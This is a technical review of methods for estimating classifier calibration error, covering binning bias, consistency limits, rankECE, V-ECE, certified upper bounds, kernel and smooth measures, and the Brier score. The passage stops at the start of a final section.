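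Without any assumptions, the binned calibration error is a lower limit on the true ECE, and the average distance between each score and its outcome is an upper limit. Both follow from Jensen's inequality. The upper limit is easy to estimate because it is a simple average. For a calibrated model with scores near 0.7, it is 0.42, which is too high to be useful. For one with scores near 0.99, it is about 0.02, which may be good enough. No method that works for every population can reliably give a tighter upper limit, because the data might have come from a scrambled population whose true ECE equals this one.

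### Tiny changes in the scores

In the two-input model of Błasiok and colleagues, a tiny change in the scores can change the true ECE a lot, because the ECE depends on which cases get exactly the same score. The same can happen with continuous scores. Suppose each case is a number x chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the event happens if the first decimal digit of x is even. A model that gives every case a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. A second model gives the score 0.5 + 0.001(x − 0.5), which differs from 0.5 by at most 0.0005. Each x now has its own score, so the probability of the event given the score is either 0 or 1, and the true ECE is about 0.5. If we round the second model's scores to two decimal places, they all become 0.5 and the ECE returns to 0.

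This is partly reasonable, because someone who knew the pattern could predict every event from the second model's scores but would learn nothing from the first model's. True ECE penalises the second model for giving scores near 50 percent when each score determines the outcome. But the two models are equally good for someone who takes the scores at face value.

A thousand cases would easily reveal this pattern, because there are only ten blocks of scores. If the tenth decimal digit decided the outcome instead, there would be ten billion blocks, and two of the thousand cases would almost never fall in the same block. The true ECE would still be 0.5, but the data would look like those from a calibrated model.

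Computers round every score, so no model's scores are strictly continuous. The rounding helps us estimate the true ECE only if it is coarse. Single-precision numbers can take about 8.4 million values between 0.5 and 1, more than most test sets have cases. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in neural networks, allows only 128. If a model outputs its scores in bfloat16, the same scores recur often in a large test set, and we can estimate the true ECE one score at a time. The result may differ from the true ECE of the same model in single precision.

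### Which comes first, the population or the sample size?

Chatterjee and Barber prove that their estimator converges for every population, and that every estimator has a large worst-case error at every sample size. These results don't conflict, because the population that produces the large error can change with the sample size.

An estimator is pointwise consistent if, for each population, it converges to the true value as the sample size n grows. The n needed for a given accuracy may depend on the population. An estimator is uniformly consistent if its worst error over all populations shrinks to zero, so one large enough n works for all of them.

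Chatterjee and Barber's estimator is pointwise but not uniformly consistent. In their example, the true frequency alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the score, so the squared calibration error is 0.04 regardless of the number of cycles. With 10,000 cycles, their bounds imply that the estimate averages at most 0.0008 with 2,000 cases and at least 0.036 with two million. The estimator converges for this population, but with ten million cycles, the average is still at most 0.0008 with two million cases.

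*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar limit for tests that examine n cases and decide whether to raise an alarm about calibration. Its Proposition 5.1 applies to every test with a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent on calibrated models. For every n, the test's worst-case chance of missing the error is at least 95 percent across populations with a continuous calibration function and a calibration error of at least 0.1. In the worst case, then, no such test does better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5 percent of the time.

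This result also implies that no estimator is uniformly consistent. If one were, we could raise an alarm whenever its estimate exceeded 0.05. With enough data, this test would catch every error of 0.1 or more and almost never raise a false alarm.

Ciosek and colleagues describe the theorem differently, writing that for some continuous calibration functions, any estimator gives an answer "wrong by a constant even with infinite data". That wording fixes one population and claims that every estimator fails on it forever, which can't be true. For any single population, a rule that always returns that population's true ECE is never wrong, and Chatterjee and Barber's estimator converges to the true ECE without being given it in advance. In Proposition 5.1, the population on which the test fails can instead be different for each n.

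| Claim | What comes first | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee and Barber's estimator converges | The population, then n grows | Proved |
| Every estimator or test has a bad worst case | The method and n, then the population | Proved |
| Some population defeats every estimator even with infinite data | The population, then the estimator, then n grows | False |

*T-Cal* may have contributed to the mistake by calling detection impossible "even when the sample size n is arbitrarily large", which is easy to read as a statement about the limit. The mistake doesn't affect the bounds that Ciosek and colleagues prove, since those apply at each finite n under stated assumptions.

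In practice, an evaluator has one test set of a fixed size and doesn't know the population, so the uniform results are the relevant ones. An estimate that has stopped changing may still be wrong. With ten million cycles, Chatterjee and Barber's estimate would stay near zero as the test set grew from a few hundred cases to well over a million.

### How much smoothness is enough?

*T-Cal* also shows what becomes possible if the signed error r is Hölder continuous. For an exponent γ of at most 1, this means that r changes by at most L·d^γ between two scores a distance d apart. With γ = 1 it is the Lipschitz condition, a smaller γ allows a rougher function, and a larger γ requires smooth derivatives too. For a yes-or-no event, the smallest root-mean-square error that any test can reliably detect is then of order

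$$n^{-2\gamma/(4\gamma+1)}$$

The test that Lee and colleagues propose reaches this limit. It computes a debiased estimate of the squared calibration error with about n^(2/(4γ+1)) bins and flags the model as miscalibrated if the estimate is too high for a calibrated model. The table uses 1 for the constants.

| Exponent γ | Bins for 10,000 cases | Data needed to detect an error ten times smaller |
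|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 460 | 1,000 times as much |
| 1 | about 40 | 320 times as much |
| 2 | about 8 | 180 times as much |

As γ approaches zero, so does the exponent in the formula, and extra data help less and less. This agrees with the result that continuity alone is not enough. Testing a full vector of probabilities for K categories is harder, because K − 1 replaces the 1 in the denominator. With ten categories and γ = 1, detecting an error ten times smaller takes about three million times as much data.

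Since nobody knows γ for a real model, Lee and colleagues also give an adaptive version that tries several numbers of bins and raises an alarm if any of the estimates is too high. This increases the smallest detectable error by only a logarithmic factor. The limit on false alarms holds however rough r is, but the test is guaranteed to catch a miscalibrated model only if r is smooth. An alarm is therefore good evidence of miscalibration even without assuming smoothness, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that the model is calibrated.

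They ran their test on simulated data in which the true frequency swung above and below the score. As the sample grew from 2,000 to 10,000 cases, the test detected faster and smaller swings. Neither a test based on ECE with fixed bins nor one that fits a logistic curve improved.

They also applied the adaptive test to image classifiers. On 40,000 ImageNet images, it rejected the hypothesis of calibration for three networks recalibrated with Platt scaling, whose estimated ECEs were between 1.4 and 1.9 percent. It did not reject the hypothesis for the same networks recalibrated with a fifth-degree polynomial, whose estimated ECEs were 0.6 to 0.7 percent. This is better evidence that Platt scaling leaves real miscalibration on ImageNet than the rising curve that Kumar and colleagues plotted, though the ordinary 15-bin estimate supported the same conclusion. On CIFAR-100, the test and the 15-bin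 estimate sometimes disagreed. For a MobileNet-v2, the test rejected calibration for a recalibrated version with an estimated ECE of 1.69 percent but not for one with 1.76 percent.

### Bounded variation

A function's total variation is the sum of all its rises and falls. It can be small even if the function jumps, as long as it doesn't jump often. According to Chatterjee and Barber, if r has total variation V, the average of their estimator is within (V + 1)/n of the squared calibration error. This rules out the scrambled population, whose total variation grows with the number of slivers.

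Bounded variation is also enough for ordinary binning if the bins have equal mass. If the highest and lowest values of r in a bin differ by v, binning underestimates the error in that bin by at most v/2. Each bin holds 1/B of the cases and the v's add up to at most V, so the discretisation gap is at most V/(2B).

This bound still holds after the scores are rescaled, whereas the Lipschitz bound may not. If temperature scaling squeezes a model's scores into a range a tenth as wide, η rises and falls by the same amounts over a shorter distance, so its slope becomes about ten times steeper. A Lipschitz constant that seems reasonable before recalibration may be far too low afterwards. The total variation of η stays the same, because an increasing transformation moves the rises and falls without changing their size.

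Ciosek and colleagues compute an upper limit on the true ECE from a finite test set, which requires a known bound on the total variation of η. The method's theoretical error shrinks like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/3) if η has two bounded derivatives.

But no test set can confirm such a bound. Ciosek and colleagues point out that this would be impossible even if we could observe η without noise at every score in the test set, because η could take any value between those scores. The same applies to a bound on the slope. Data can only refute these assumptions. For example, if the event frequency clearly falls from one well-filled bin to the next, η isn't increasing, but a steady rise shows only that the average of η increases from bin to bin.

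### Is a trained classifier's calibration function increasing?

Ciosek and colleagues argue that η should usually be increasing, because training teaches a classifier to give higher scores to positive cases. If η is increasing, its total variation is at most 1, since it can only rise from 0 to 1. The score also rises by at most 1, so V is at most 2 for r, and the gap with equal-mass bins is at most 1/B, or 0.067 with 15 bins.

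Adding the noise term √(B/n) gives an error bound that holds for every population with an increasing η. On average, the estimate is within 0.09 of the true ECE with 10,000 cases and 34 bins, and within 0.02 with a million cases and 159 bins. The binned estimate is therefore uniformly consistent under this assumption, but the bound is too loose to confirm an ECE of one or two percent on a test set of ordinary size.

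It seems safe to assume that η increases overall, but it may dip in places. For example, a skin cancer classifier might learn to give high scores to photographs that contain a ruler, because doctors often measure suspicious moles. If many of the photographs that score about 0.95 are harmless moles next to a ruler, cancer could be less common at 0.95 than at 0.90. A single dip like this does little harm. If the frequency drops by 0.2 and then recovers, V rises by 0.4 and the largest possible gap increases from 1/B to 1.2/B.

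Many small dips are worse. Suppose a model sorts cases into a thousand groups and gives each group a different score, estimated from about a hundred training cases. Chance moves these scores by several percentage points, so the order of groups with similar scores is close to random. If η typically changes by 0.05 from one score to the next, its total variation is about 50. The bound on the gap with 100 bins is then about 0.25, which is too large to be useful. A single decision tree behaves much like this model, but it has few enough distinct scores to give each its own bin. A random forest averages many trees and may have far too many distinct scores to do the same. Lee and colleagues single out trees and forests trained on discrete features as models for which smoothness might fail badly.

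Lee and colleagues sketch an argument that η should be smooth for neural networks. If each image has one correct label, η(s) is the fraction of possible images with score s for which the event happens. When s changes slightly, the set of images with that score should change only slightly, provided the network is a smooth function of its input and the boundaries between categories are not too jagged. They call the condition on the boundaries essentially unverifiable. They think it is reasonable for ImageNet categories, but that is a judgement about photographs, and testing the classifier on more of them can't settle it.

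## What can be used instead, and what does each alternative guarantee?

No method can estimate true ECE accurately for every population, so every alternative to binning involves some compromise. V-ECE and rankECE estimate the calibration error but tend to underestimate it. Ciosek and colleagues compute an upper limit on the error, which requires either a well-behaved calibration function or a classifier that adds noise to its scores. Smooth and kernel-based measures replace true ECE with a quantity that is easier to estimate.

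### rankECE: multiplying the errors of neighbours

Chatterjee and Barber estimate the squared calibration error without bins. To compute their rankECE, sort the n cases by score and take each case's residual u, the outcome minus the score. Then multiply each residual by the next one in the list, add up the products and divide by n:

$$\widehat{\text{rankECE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} u_{i}\,u_{i+1}, \qquad u_i = y_i - s_i$$

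If two cases had exactly the same score s, each residual would average η(s) − s. Their outcomes are independent, so the product of the residuals would average (η(s) − s)², the squared gap at that score. Neighbours in the sorted list have almost the same score, so the average of their product is close to this. Like the estimate by Sun and colleagues, the formula never multiplies a residual by itself, so it avoids the plug-in estimate's upward bias. But it uses only pairs of neighbours, so it behaves like a debiased estimate with two cases per bin.

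For the nine pictures in Pavlovic's example, the residuals, sorted by confidence, are −0.51, 0.42, −0.63, 0.36, 0.30, 0.22, 0.17, 0.15 and −0.92. The eight products of adjacent residuals add up to −0.607, and dividing by nine gives −0.067. Like the debiased binned estimate, rankECE can be negative. For a calibrated model with so few cases, its estimates would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.065, so −0.067 is an ordinary result.

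When a model gives many cases the same score, for instance after histogram binning, Chatterjee and Barber average the formula over all possible orders of the tied cases. They also give a shortcut that avoids listing the orders.

On average, rankECE lies between zero and the squared calibration error for any model and population. The upper limit follows from the inequality ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2. Given the scores, the product of two neighbouring residuals averages r(s_i) r(s_{i+1}), where r is the signed error at each score. Each case appears in at most two products, so the sum of these averages can't exceed the sum of the squared errors. It falls short only to the extent that r changes between neighbours.

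For an increasing η and 10,000 cases, the earlier total-variation bound, (V + 1)/n, limits that shortfall to 0.0003. Chatterjee and Barber also prove that, for any B bins, the average rankECE is at most 4B/n below the binned squared error, so rankECE misses little of the miscalibration that a binned estimate would detect. With four or more cases, the average rankECE is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated, whereas binned calibration error can be zero for a miscalibrated model.

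A single estimate can be much further from the truth than the estimator's average is. Chatterjee and Barber prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an estimate lies within √(81 ln(2/δ)/(32n)) of that average. For 10,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, this bound is 0.031, which is large for a squared error. Typical noise is smaller. For a calibrated model with scores near 0.9, their large-sample formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0009.

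The debiased binned estimate is even less noisy. With 50 equal-mass bins and the same 10,000 cases, its standard deviation is about 0.00009, because it averages over roughly a million pairs of cases while rankECE uses 9,999. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent for calibrated models, the smallest root-mean-square error that can be distinguished from zero is about 3.8 percent for rankECE and about 1.2 percent for the binned estimate. rankECE would need a million cases to match it. rankECE therefore suits large test sets and calibration functions that might be irregular, but debiased bins are better for a smooth η and a modest test set.

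Chatterjee and Barber tested rankECE on four language models that judge whether a review is positive. Two were trained to classify sentences from film reviews, one to classify tweets, and one to predict star ratings in six languages. The researchers took 50,000 Amazon reviews, drew samples of 100 to 10,000 from them, and compared the estimates on each sample with a reference value from all 50,000. They repeated this 100 times per sample size, then did the same with Yelp reviews.

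For all four models and both sets of reviews, the average rankECE was closer to the reference than the binned estimates. With n/20 bins, the estimates stayed too high. Ten bins worked well for the tweet and star-rating models but not for the two film-review models. With √n bins, the estimates approached the reference gradually, and with n^(1/3) bins they were still visibly off for the film-review models.

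This is good evidence that rankECE has less bias than ordinary binning, but it doesn't show whether rankECE is better than debiased binning, because all the binned estimates in the comparison were uncorrected. The reference value was itself a debiased binned estimate, so it excluded any errors that cancelled within its bins. The plots show averages over 100 samples, with error bars for the average. A user has only a single estimate, which varies about ten times as much as that average.

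A low rankECE has a direct meaning for decisions. Suppose someone acts whenever the score exceeds a threshold τ, and a false alarm costs τ while a missed event costs 1 − τ. Chatterjee and Barber show that no increasing or decreasing adjustment of the scores could lower the average cost by more than

$$\sqrt{\text{rankECE} + \frac{16}{n}}$$

where rankECE stands for the average of the estimate. If that is 0.0004 and n is 10,000, the possible saving is at most about 0.045. Adjustments that change direction M − 1 times have a similar limit, with 8(M + 1) in place of 16.

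### V-ECE: what recalibration would gain

Replacing each score s from a miscalibrated model with η(s) would improve its predictions. For squared loss, the improvement is exactly the squared calibration error. Berta and colleagues use this to turn measuring calibration into a prediction problem. Their V-ECE fits a recalibration map ĝ on part of the test set and measures how much ĝ lowers the loss on the rest.

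No map can reduce the expected loss more than η does, so on average the estimate can't exceed the true calibration error. This holds however bad ĝ is, as long as it was fitted without the cases used to evaluate it. For squared loss, the estimate falls short on average by the mean of (ĝ(s) − η(s))². If a model's scores all differ from η(s) by 0.02 and the fitted map does too, the estimate is zero on average, although the squared calibration error is 0.0004.

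The usual ECE takes the absolute gap, and Berta and colleagues prove that no single proper scoring rule corresponds to it. They get around this by using a different rule for each score. For a yes-or-no event, the result is a simple formula:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sign}\bigl(\hat g(s_i)-s_i\bigr)\,(y_i-s_i)$$

Suppose a case has a score of 0.7 and ĝ gives a lower probability. The case then contributes 0.7 if the event doesn't happen and −0.3 if it does. If the true frequency is 0.6, the average contribution is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.1, which is the size of the gap. The result is the same whether ĝ is 0.65 or 0.2, because the formula uses only the direction. If ĝ were wrongly above 0.7, the average contribution would be −0.1. Each case where ĝ gets the direction wrong therefore contributes, on average, too little by twice its gap. These errors tend to occur where the gap is small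 and hard to detect.

The plug-in estimate uses the same formula as V-ECE, with one sign per bin chosen from the same cases used to compute the estimate. Every bin therefore contributes a positive amount or zero, even when its gap is only noise. V-ECE avoids this by using different cases to choose the signs.

The method divides the test set into five parts, fits ĝ on four of them and evaluates it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for evaluation. The default map starts with temperature scaling and corrects the remaining miscalibration with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. It takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases for a yes-or-no event on a laptop, while binning takes a fraction of a millisecond. The user can replace the map with any other recalibration method. A poor choice lowers the estimate, but the bound still holds.

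Berta and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero. This always brings an individual estimate closer to the truth but slightly weakens the bound on the average. For a calibrated model with scores near 0.9 and 10,000 cases, the truncated estimate would average about 0.001, compared with 0.009 for the plug-in estimate with 15 equal-mass bins.

Unlike the binned estimate, the same fitted map can also split the calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which add up to the total.

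#### The V-ECE benchmark

Comparing estimators requires classifiers whose true calibration error is known. To create this setting, Berta and colleagues took the scores of real classifiers and generated new outcomes for them. They used eight models on each of 22 binary and 21 multiclass tabular datasets, which gave 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers. For each classifier, they trained a separate model on up to 10,000 held-out cases to predict the outcome from the score, treated its predictions as the true calibration function, and drew three sets of outcomes from it. Half of the binary classifiers had a true ECE below 0.012, so most of the binary results concern models that are already well calibrated.

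The benchmark covered 17 binary estimators, eight of them versions of V-ECE with different recalibration maps. The table shows some of the appendix results for the absolute error. "Total error" is the sum of an estimator's errors divided by the sum of the true values.

| Estimator, binary case | Total error | Median ratio of estimate to truth | Estimates above the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE, default map | 22% | 0.84 | 27% |
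| 15 equal-mass bins | 28% | 1.21 | 75% |
| 15 equal-width bins | 34% | 1.33 | 88% |
| Smooth ECE | 37% | 1.43 | 87% |
| Kernel estimate | 88% | 2.20 | 97% |

V-ECE errs in the direction that the theory predicts, while binning with noisy data errs in the opposite direction. It is less clear whether V-ECE is more accurate than 15 equal-mass bins, because the paper's appendix describes V-ECE as significantly more accurate, but its main text describes the two as statistically tied.

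A similar conflict affects the squared error. According to the main text, V-ECE significantly outperforms the debiased binned estimate. But in the appendix, the debiased estimate is slightly ahead, scoring 0.09 against 0.11 on a scale where 1 means always the worst, and the difference is not significant. The median ratio of the estimate to the true value was 0.97 for the debiased estimate and 0.48 for V-ECE. Berta and colleagues also ran the debiased estimate with equal-width bins, although Roelofs and colleagues had found less bias with equal-mass bins. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to abandon debiased bins for the squared error of a yes-or-no event.

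The evidence for V-ECE is much stronger with many categories, where the whole vector of probabilities has to match the true frequencies and binning becomes unworkable. For the absolute error summed over the categories, V-ECE had a total error of 26 percent, compared with 111 percent for a kernel estimate that was typically more than twice the true value. V-ECE was the most accurate of the five multiclass estimators in both the main text and the appendix. But four of the five were versions of V-ECE, so the kernel estimate was the only other method it was compared with.

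An estimator can be wrong about every model's calibration error and still rank the models correctly. Within each binary dataset, the ranking of the eight models by ordinary equal-width ECE had an average correlation of 0.79 with the true ranking, compared with 0.66 for V-ECE. Equal-width ECE identified the best-calibrated model 59 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for V-ECE. Berta and colleagues explain that an upward bias shared by all the models doesn't change their order. In the multiclass case, however, V-ECE ranked the models best.

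The benchmark can't show how the estimators perform when η is very irregular. Its "true" calibration functions come from a model that learned them from at most 10,000 cases, so they have no oscillations too fine to detect with that much data. The benchmark mainly compares how sampling noise affects the estimators.

### Upper limits on true ECE

Certifying a model requires an upper limit on its calibration error, which an estimate that tends to be too low doesn't provide. Ciosek and colleagues offer two upper limits that hold with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, at a finite sample size. Both are limits on the true ECE, so they can be read directly as probability gaps.

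One of them assumes that the total variation of η is at most some known V. The method fits a step function η̂ to half of the data, sorted by score, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i-v_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}|v_{i+1}-v_i|$$

where m is the number of cases in that half and v_i is the height of the step function at case i. The penalty on the jumps merges neighbouring cases into flat stretches, so the method in effect chooses its own bins. A formula sets λ from m and the confidence level. The average distance between s and η̂(s) on the other half of the data is the starting point for the upper limit. The method then adds allowances for the noise in that average and for the difference between η̂ and η.

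These allowances are large. One of them covers the step from the cases used for fitting to the whole population. It is about 0.048 when V = 1, the fitted function also rises by 1 in total, 10,000 cases are used for fitting, and the 95 percent confidence is split evenly over the four allowances. With the other allowances added, even a perfectly calibrated model would get an upper limit above 0.05. Using a million cases for fitting would reduce the 0.048 to 0.005.

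The other limit comes from changing the classifier, so it needs no assumption about the original η. Each score the classifier produces is replaced with a random score nearby, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution of width h. A score of 0.70 might become 0.68 one time and 0.71 the next. Cases with slightly different original scores can now get the same score, so fine patterns in η average out. Ciosek and colleagues prove that the new calibration function has a slope of at most 1/(2h) and a second derivative of at most 3/(2h²), however jagged the old one was. These limits let them estimate the new function by averaging the outcomes of cases with nearby scores, and bound the error of that estimate.

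Adding noise resembles the scaling-binning approach of Kumar and colleagues because both change the model to make its error measurable. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the changed model. In the earlier example where the tenth decimal digit decides the outcome, the original model has a true ECE of about 0.5. Adding noise would remove nearly all of that error, so a low limit on the noisy model's ECE would not apply to the original.

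Ciosek and colleagues measured the noise's effect on the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. They tried classifiers for film reviews, spam and small photographs, and adjusted the training loss to account for the noise. With h = 1/64, the area was almost the same as without noise in all three tasks. They suggest choosing the largest h that doesn't reduce the area.

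That test measures only ranking, and the noise can also harm calibration. With h = 1/64, a score moves by about 0.018 on average, so a perfectly calibrated model that always gives 0.5 would then have a true ECE of about 0.018. The harm is smaller when the original scores are spread out, because the upward and downward moves then balance at each new score. Users may also dislike a system that gives the same patient a different risk on each visit to the page.

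The larger drawback is that the method needs about ten million labelled cases to get within about 0.02 of the true value with h = 1/64 in the experiments, though the paper's list of limitations gives the precision as about 0.01. Most test sets are too small for this, but a company that logs millions of clicks could use it. Ciosek and colleagues say they know of no approach with certified guarantees that does better in this setting.

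On three of four artificial calibration functions, the ordinary binned estimate was extremely competitive with the certified methods. On the fourth, its error stayed large even with more data, while the errors of the certified methods kept falling. The noise-based method was the most efficient of the certified methods and gave the tightest limits on calibration error for four real datasets, including the Amazon and Yelp reviews.

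The proof for the noise-based limit has a gap. It uses the error of η̂ averaged over all possible training outcomes when it should use the error for the outcomes that actually occurred, so as written it doesn't guarantee the stated confidence for a particular training set. Adding a term that shrinks as the data grow should fix this, but would raise the limit slightly.

### Letting the data choose the bins or weights

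Roelofs and colleagues keep the binned formula but use the data to set the number of bins. Their monotonic sweep starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time as long as the event frequencies rise from each bin to the next. When adding a bin breaks this order, the method returns the estimate from the last number of bins that preserved it. The user doesn't have to choose any settings, and the result can be read as a probability gap.

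Pavlovic's nine pictures show how this limits the noise. With two bins, of four and five pictures, the event frequencies increase from 50 to 80 percent. With three bins they are 33, 100 and 67 percent, and because of the drop from 100 to 67, the sweep stops at two bins. Using absolute gaps, the estimate is 0.049, compared with 0.244 from the three equal-mass bins.

The method assumes that η is increasing. Roelofs and colleagues argue that it should be, because a model that maximises the likelihood has a convex ROC curve given unlimited data, and a convex ROC curve implies an increasing calibration function. They treat any decrease in the observed frequencies as an artefact of the sample. But a shortcut such as the ruler in the skin cancer photographs could still make η decrease in places.

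If η decreases, the sweep can greatly underestimate ECE. One example is the model whose scores lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and whose event happens only when the score is below 0.5. With two bins, the event frequencies are already 1 and 0, so the sweep falls back to a single bin and returns 0, although the true ECE is 0.55. More data doesn't help, because the frequencies stay in the wrong order. For perfectly calibrated models, the sweep overestimates ECE, and by more than debiased equal-mass bins do.

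Kernel estimates replace bins with a weighted average. They estimate η at a score by averaging all the outcomes, with more weight on cases with similar scores. A bandwidth h controls how quickly the weights fall off with distance. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues, 2024) uses weights that suit whole vectors of probabilities. The estimate then compares each prediction with its weighted average, using any distance that comes from a proper scoring rule. The estimate changes smoothly with the scores, so it can also be part of a network's training loss.

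One such distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the extra log-loss from predicting s when the true frequency is η(s). For a score of 0.6 and a true frequency of 0.5, it is about 0.02, even though the probability gap is 0.1. It becomes infinite if the model gives a probability of 0 to something that sometimes happens. It is useful for someone who cares about log-loss, but a reader can't interpret it as a probability gap.

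Popordanoska and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks like 1/n and the random error like 1/√n. Their proof treats the weighted average as a ratio of two sample means, which is correct when the bandwidth stays fixed. But with a fixed bandwidth, the average converges to a smoothed version of η, so opposite errors at nearby scores cancel much as they do in a bin. For the average to converge to η itself, the bandwidth has to shrink as the data grow. Each average then depends on a smaller share of the cases, so it converges more slowly.

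In their benchmark of 17 binary estimators, Berta and colleagues tested an earlier estimator with the same kind of weights and chose its bandwidth automatically. It had the largest errors. When they kept its recalibration map but calculated the loss reduction instead of the distance, the total error in the binary case fell from 88 to 31 percent. The weighted average was therefore of some use as an estimate of η, and most of the error came from treating its noise as miscalibration.

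### Measures that forgive small shifts

True ECE can jump when scores barely change, so Błasiok and colleagues propose instead measuring how far the scores would have to move to make the model calibrated. In their two-input model with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, this distance from calibration is at most 0.01, while the true ECE is 0.49.

The smooth calibration error is a more practical quantity that stays close to this distance in the polynomial sense of Błasiok and colleagues. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, give its definition as

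$$\sup_{h}\; E\bigl[\,h(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\,\bigr]$$

where h ranges over all functions with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. If h could jump freely, it would equal 1 wherever the scores are too low and −1 wherever they are too high, and the result would be the true ECE. The limit on the slope prevents h from switching quickly, so nearby errors of opposite sign mostly cancel. In the two-input model, h can differ by at most 0.02 between the two scores, which gives a smooth calibration error of 0.0049.

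The advantage of the smooth calibration error is that it can be estimated without assumptions about η. Futami and Nitanda cite a result of Błasiok and colleagues that the error of the sample version shrinks like 1/√n for every population. To compute the sample version, one chooses a number between −1 and 1 for each case to maximise the average product of these numbers with the residuals. The numbers for any two cases may differ by no more than their scores do. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and it has no settings to tune.

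But smooth calibration error can't be read as an average probability gap. Suppose a model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.5 are too low by 0.05 while scores above 0.5 are too high by 0.05. The true ECE is 0.05, but the smooth calibration error is only 0.0125, because h can change only gradually, from 0.5 at a score of 0 to −0.5 at a score of 1. If every score were instead too high by 0.05 (or by slightly less for scores near 0), h could be −1 everywhere and both measures would be about 0.05.

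The smooth calibration error also bounds how much recalibration can help. Suppose we recalibrate by adding to each score a function of that score with a slope of at most 1. Futami and Nitanda report that the largest possible reduction in squared loss is then at least the square of the smooth calibration error and at most twice that error. If the error is 0.01, the largest reduction is between 0.0001 and 0.02, so a user can judge only roughly whether recalibration could be worthwhile.

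Smooth ECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, is a related measure with an almost identical name. It places each residual at its score, smooths the residuals with a bell curve of width σ, and integrates the absolute value of the result. The method chooses σ to equal the measured error, so worse-calibrated models get more smoothing. With unlimited data, smooth ECE cannot exceed the true ECE, yet 87 percent of the estimates in the benchmark by Berta and colleagues were too high. Much of this is probably because the models closest to calibrated get the least smoothing, which leaves the most noise in their estimates. Smooth ECE was among the best measures for ranking binary models, with a correlation of 0.78.

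### Kernel calibration error

Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah proposed the kernel calibration error in 2019. For a yes-or-no event, its squared version averages the product of residuals over all pairs of different cases, weighting each pair by how similar its scores are. The weight falls off gradually as scores become less similar, whereas rankECE gives full weight to neighbours and none to other pairs. The kernel calibration error also works for vectors of probabilities, since it needs only a measure of similarity between predictions.

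The sample version, averaged over all pairs, is an unbiased estimate of its target, for the same reason as the debiased binned estimate. But the target depends on the similarity function. Doubling all the weights doubles the squared error, so a value of 0.003 has no meaning in terms of probabilities. This doesn't matter when testing whether a model is calibrated at all, which is what Chatterjee and Barber used the estimate for.

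In simulations, the test based on all pairs detected miscalibration about as often as the large-sample test based on rankECE. The all-pairs test also needs 100 rounds of resampling to find its threshold, so it took about 60 milliseconds for 500 cases, compared with 0.025 milliseconds for the rankECE test. A faster version that uses fewer pairs had less power.

### Limits from the Brier score

The square root of the Brier score is also an upper limit on the root-mean-square calibration error. In the two-part split described earlier, the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a refinement term that can't be negative. For a yes-or-no event, that term is the average of η(s)(1 − η(s)). In 2022, Gruber and Buettner developed this into a general framework that pairs other proper scoring rules with corresponding calibration errors. Popordanoska and colleagues build on that framework.

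The Brier score is an average over the test cases, so it is easy to estimate without bias and has nothing to tune. Its square root is an upper bound on calibration error, but this bound is usually too loose. A perfectly calibrated model with scores near 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09, which gives a bound of 0.30 even though the true calibration error is zero.

The difference between two Brier scores is more informative about calibration than a single score. Platt scaling with a positive slope gives different new scores to cases with different old scores, so it leaves the refinement term unchanged. Any fall in the population Brier score therefore equals the fall in squared calibration error. If Platt scaling lowers the population score from 0.110 to 0.106, the squared calibration error has fallen by 0.004, however irregular η is. A test set gives an unbiased estimate of this change, though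 not of the error that remains.

The argument doesn't fully apply to the top-label scores that most ECE figures describe. With more than two categories, two pictures with the same top score can have different top scores after temperature scaling, because the new score also depends on the other categories' scores. The refinement of the top score can therefore change. The identity still holds for the Brier score of the whole probability vector.

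In the table, "low" and "high" compare the usual result with the model's true calibration error, unless the entry names another target.

| Method | What it targets | Which way it errs | What the user chooses | Reads as a probability gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rankECE | Squared calibration error | Low on average, with wide scatter | Nothing | After taking the square root |
| V-ECE | Absolute, squared and other errors, also for many categories | Low on average, apart from the effect of removing negative values | Recalibration map | Yes, for the absolute error |
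| Limit under bounded variation | Upper limit on true ECE | High | V and the confidence level | Yes |
| Limit with added noise | Upper limit on the noisy model's true ECE | High | Noise width and confidence level | Yes |
| Monotonic sweep | Root-mean-square or absolute error | High for calibrated models, low if η decreases | Nothing | Yes |
| Kernel estimate | Squared, Kullback–Leibler and other errors | High in the benchmark | Weights and bandwidth | Only for some distances |
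| Smooth calibration error | Errors that persist across nearby scores | Target never above true ECE | Nothing | No |
| Smooth ECE | Absolute error after smoothing | High in the benchmark | Nothing | Roughly |
| Kernel calibration error | Products of residuals, weighted by similarity | No bias for its own target | Similarity function | No |
| Brier score | Upper limit on squared calibration error | High by the refinement term | Nothing | Its square root is an upper limit on one |

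## How often does the flaw change a practical conclusion?

How often the flaw changes a conclusion depends on how the estimate is used and how well calibrated the models already are. If a network is badly overconfident, almost any set of bins will show it. After recalibration, the remaining errors are often no larger than the sampling noise, and changing the bins can change which method looks best. The inconsistency matters most to someone who has to certify that the error is below a limit, because fixed bins can give an estimate below the limit when the true error is above it. Binning need not hide any error when a language model states confidences such as 90 or 95, because each value can have its own bin.

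### Stating one model's error

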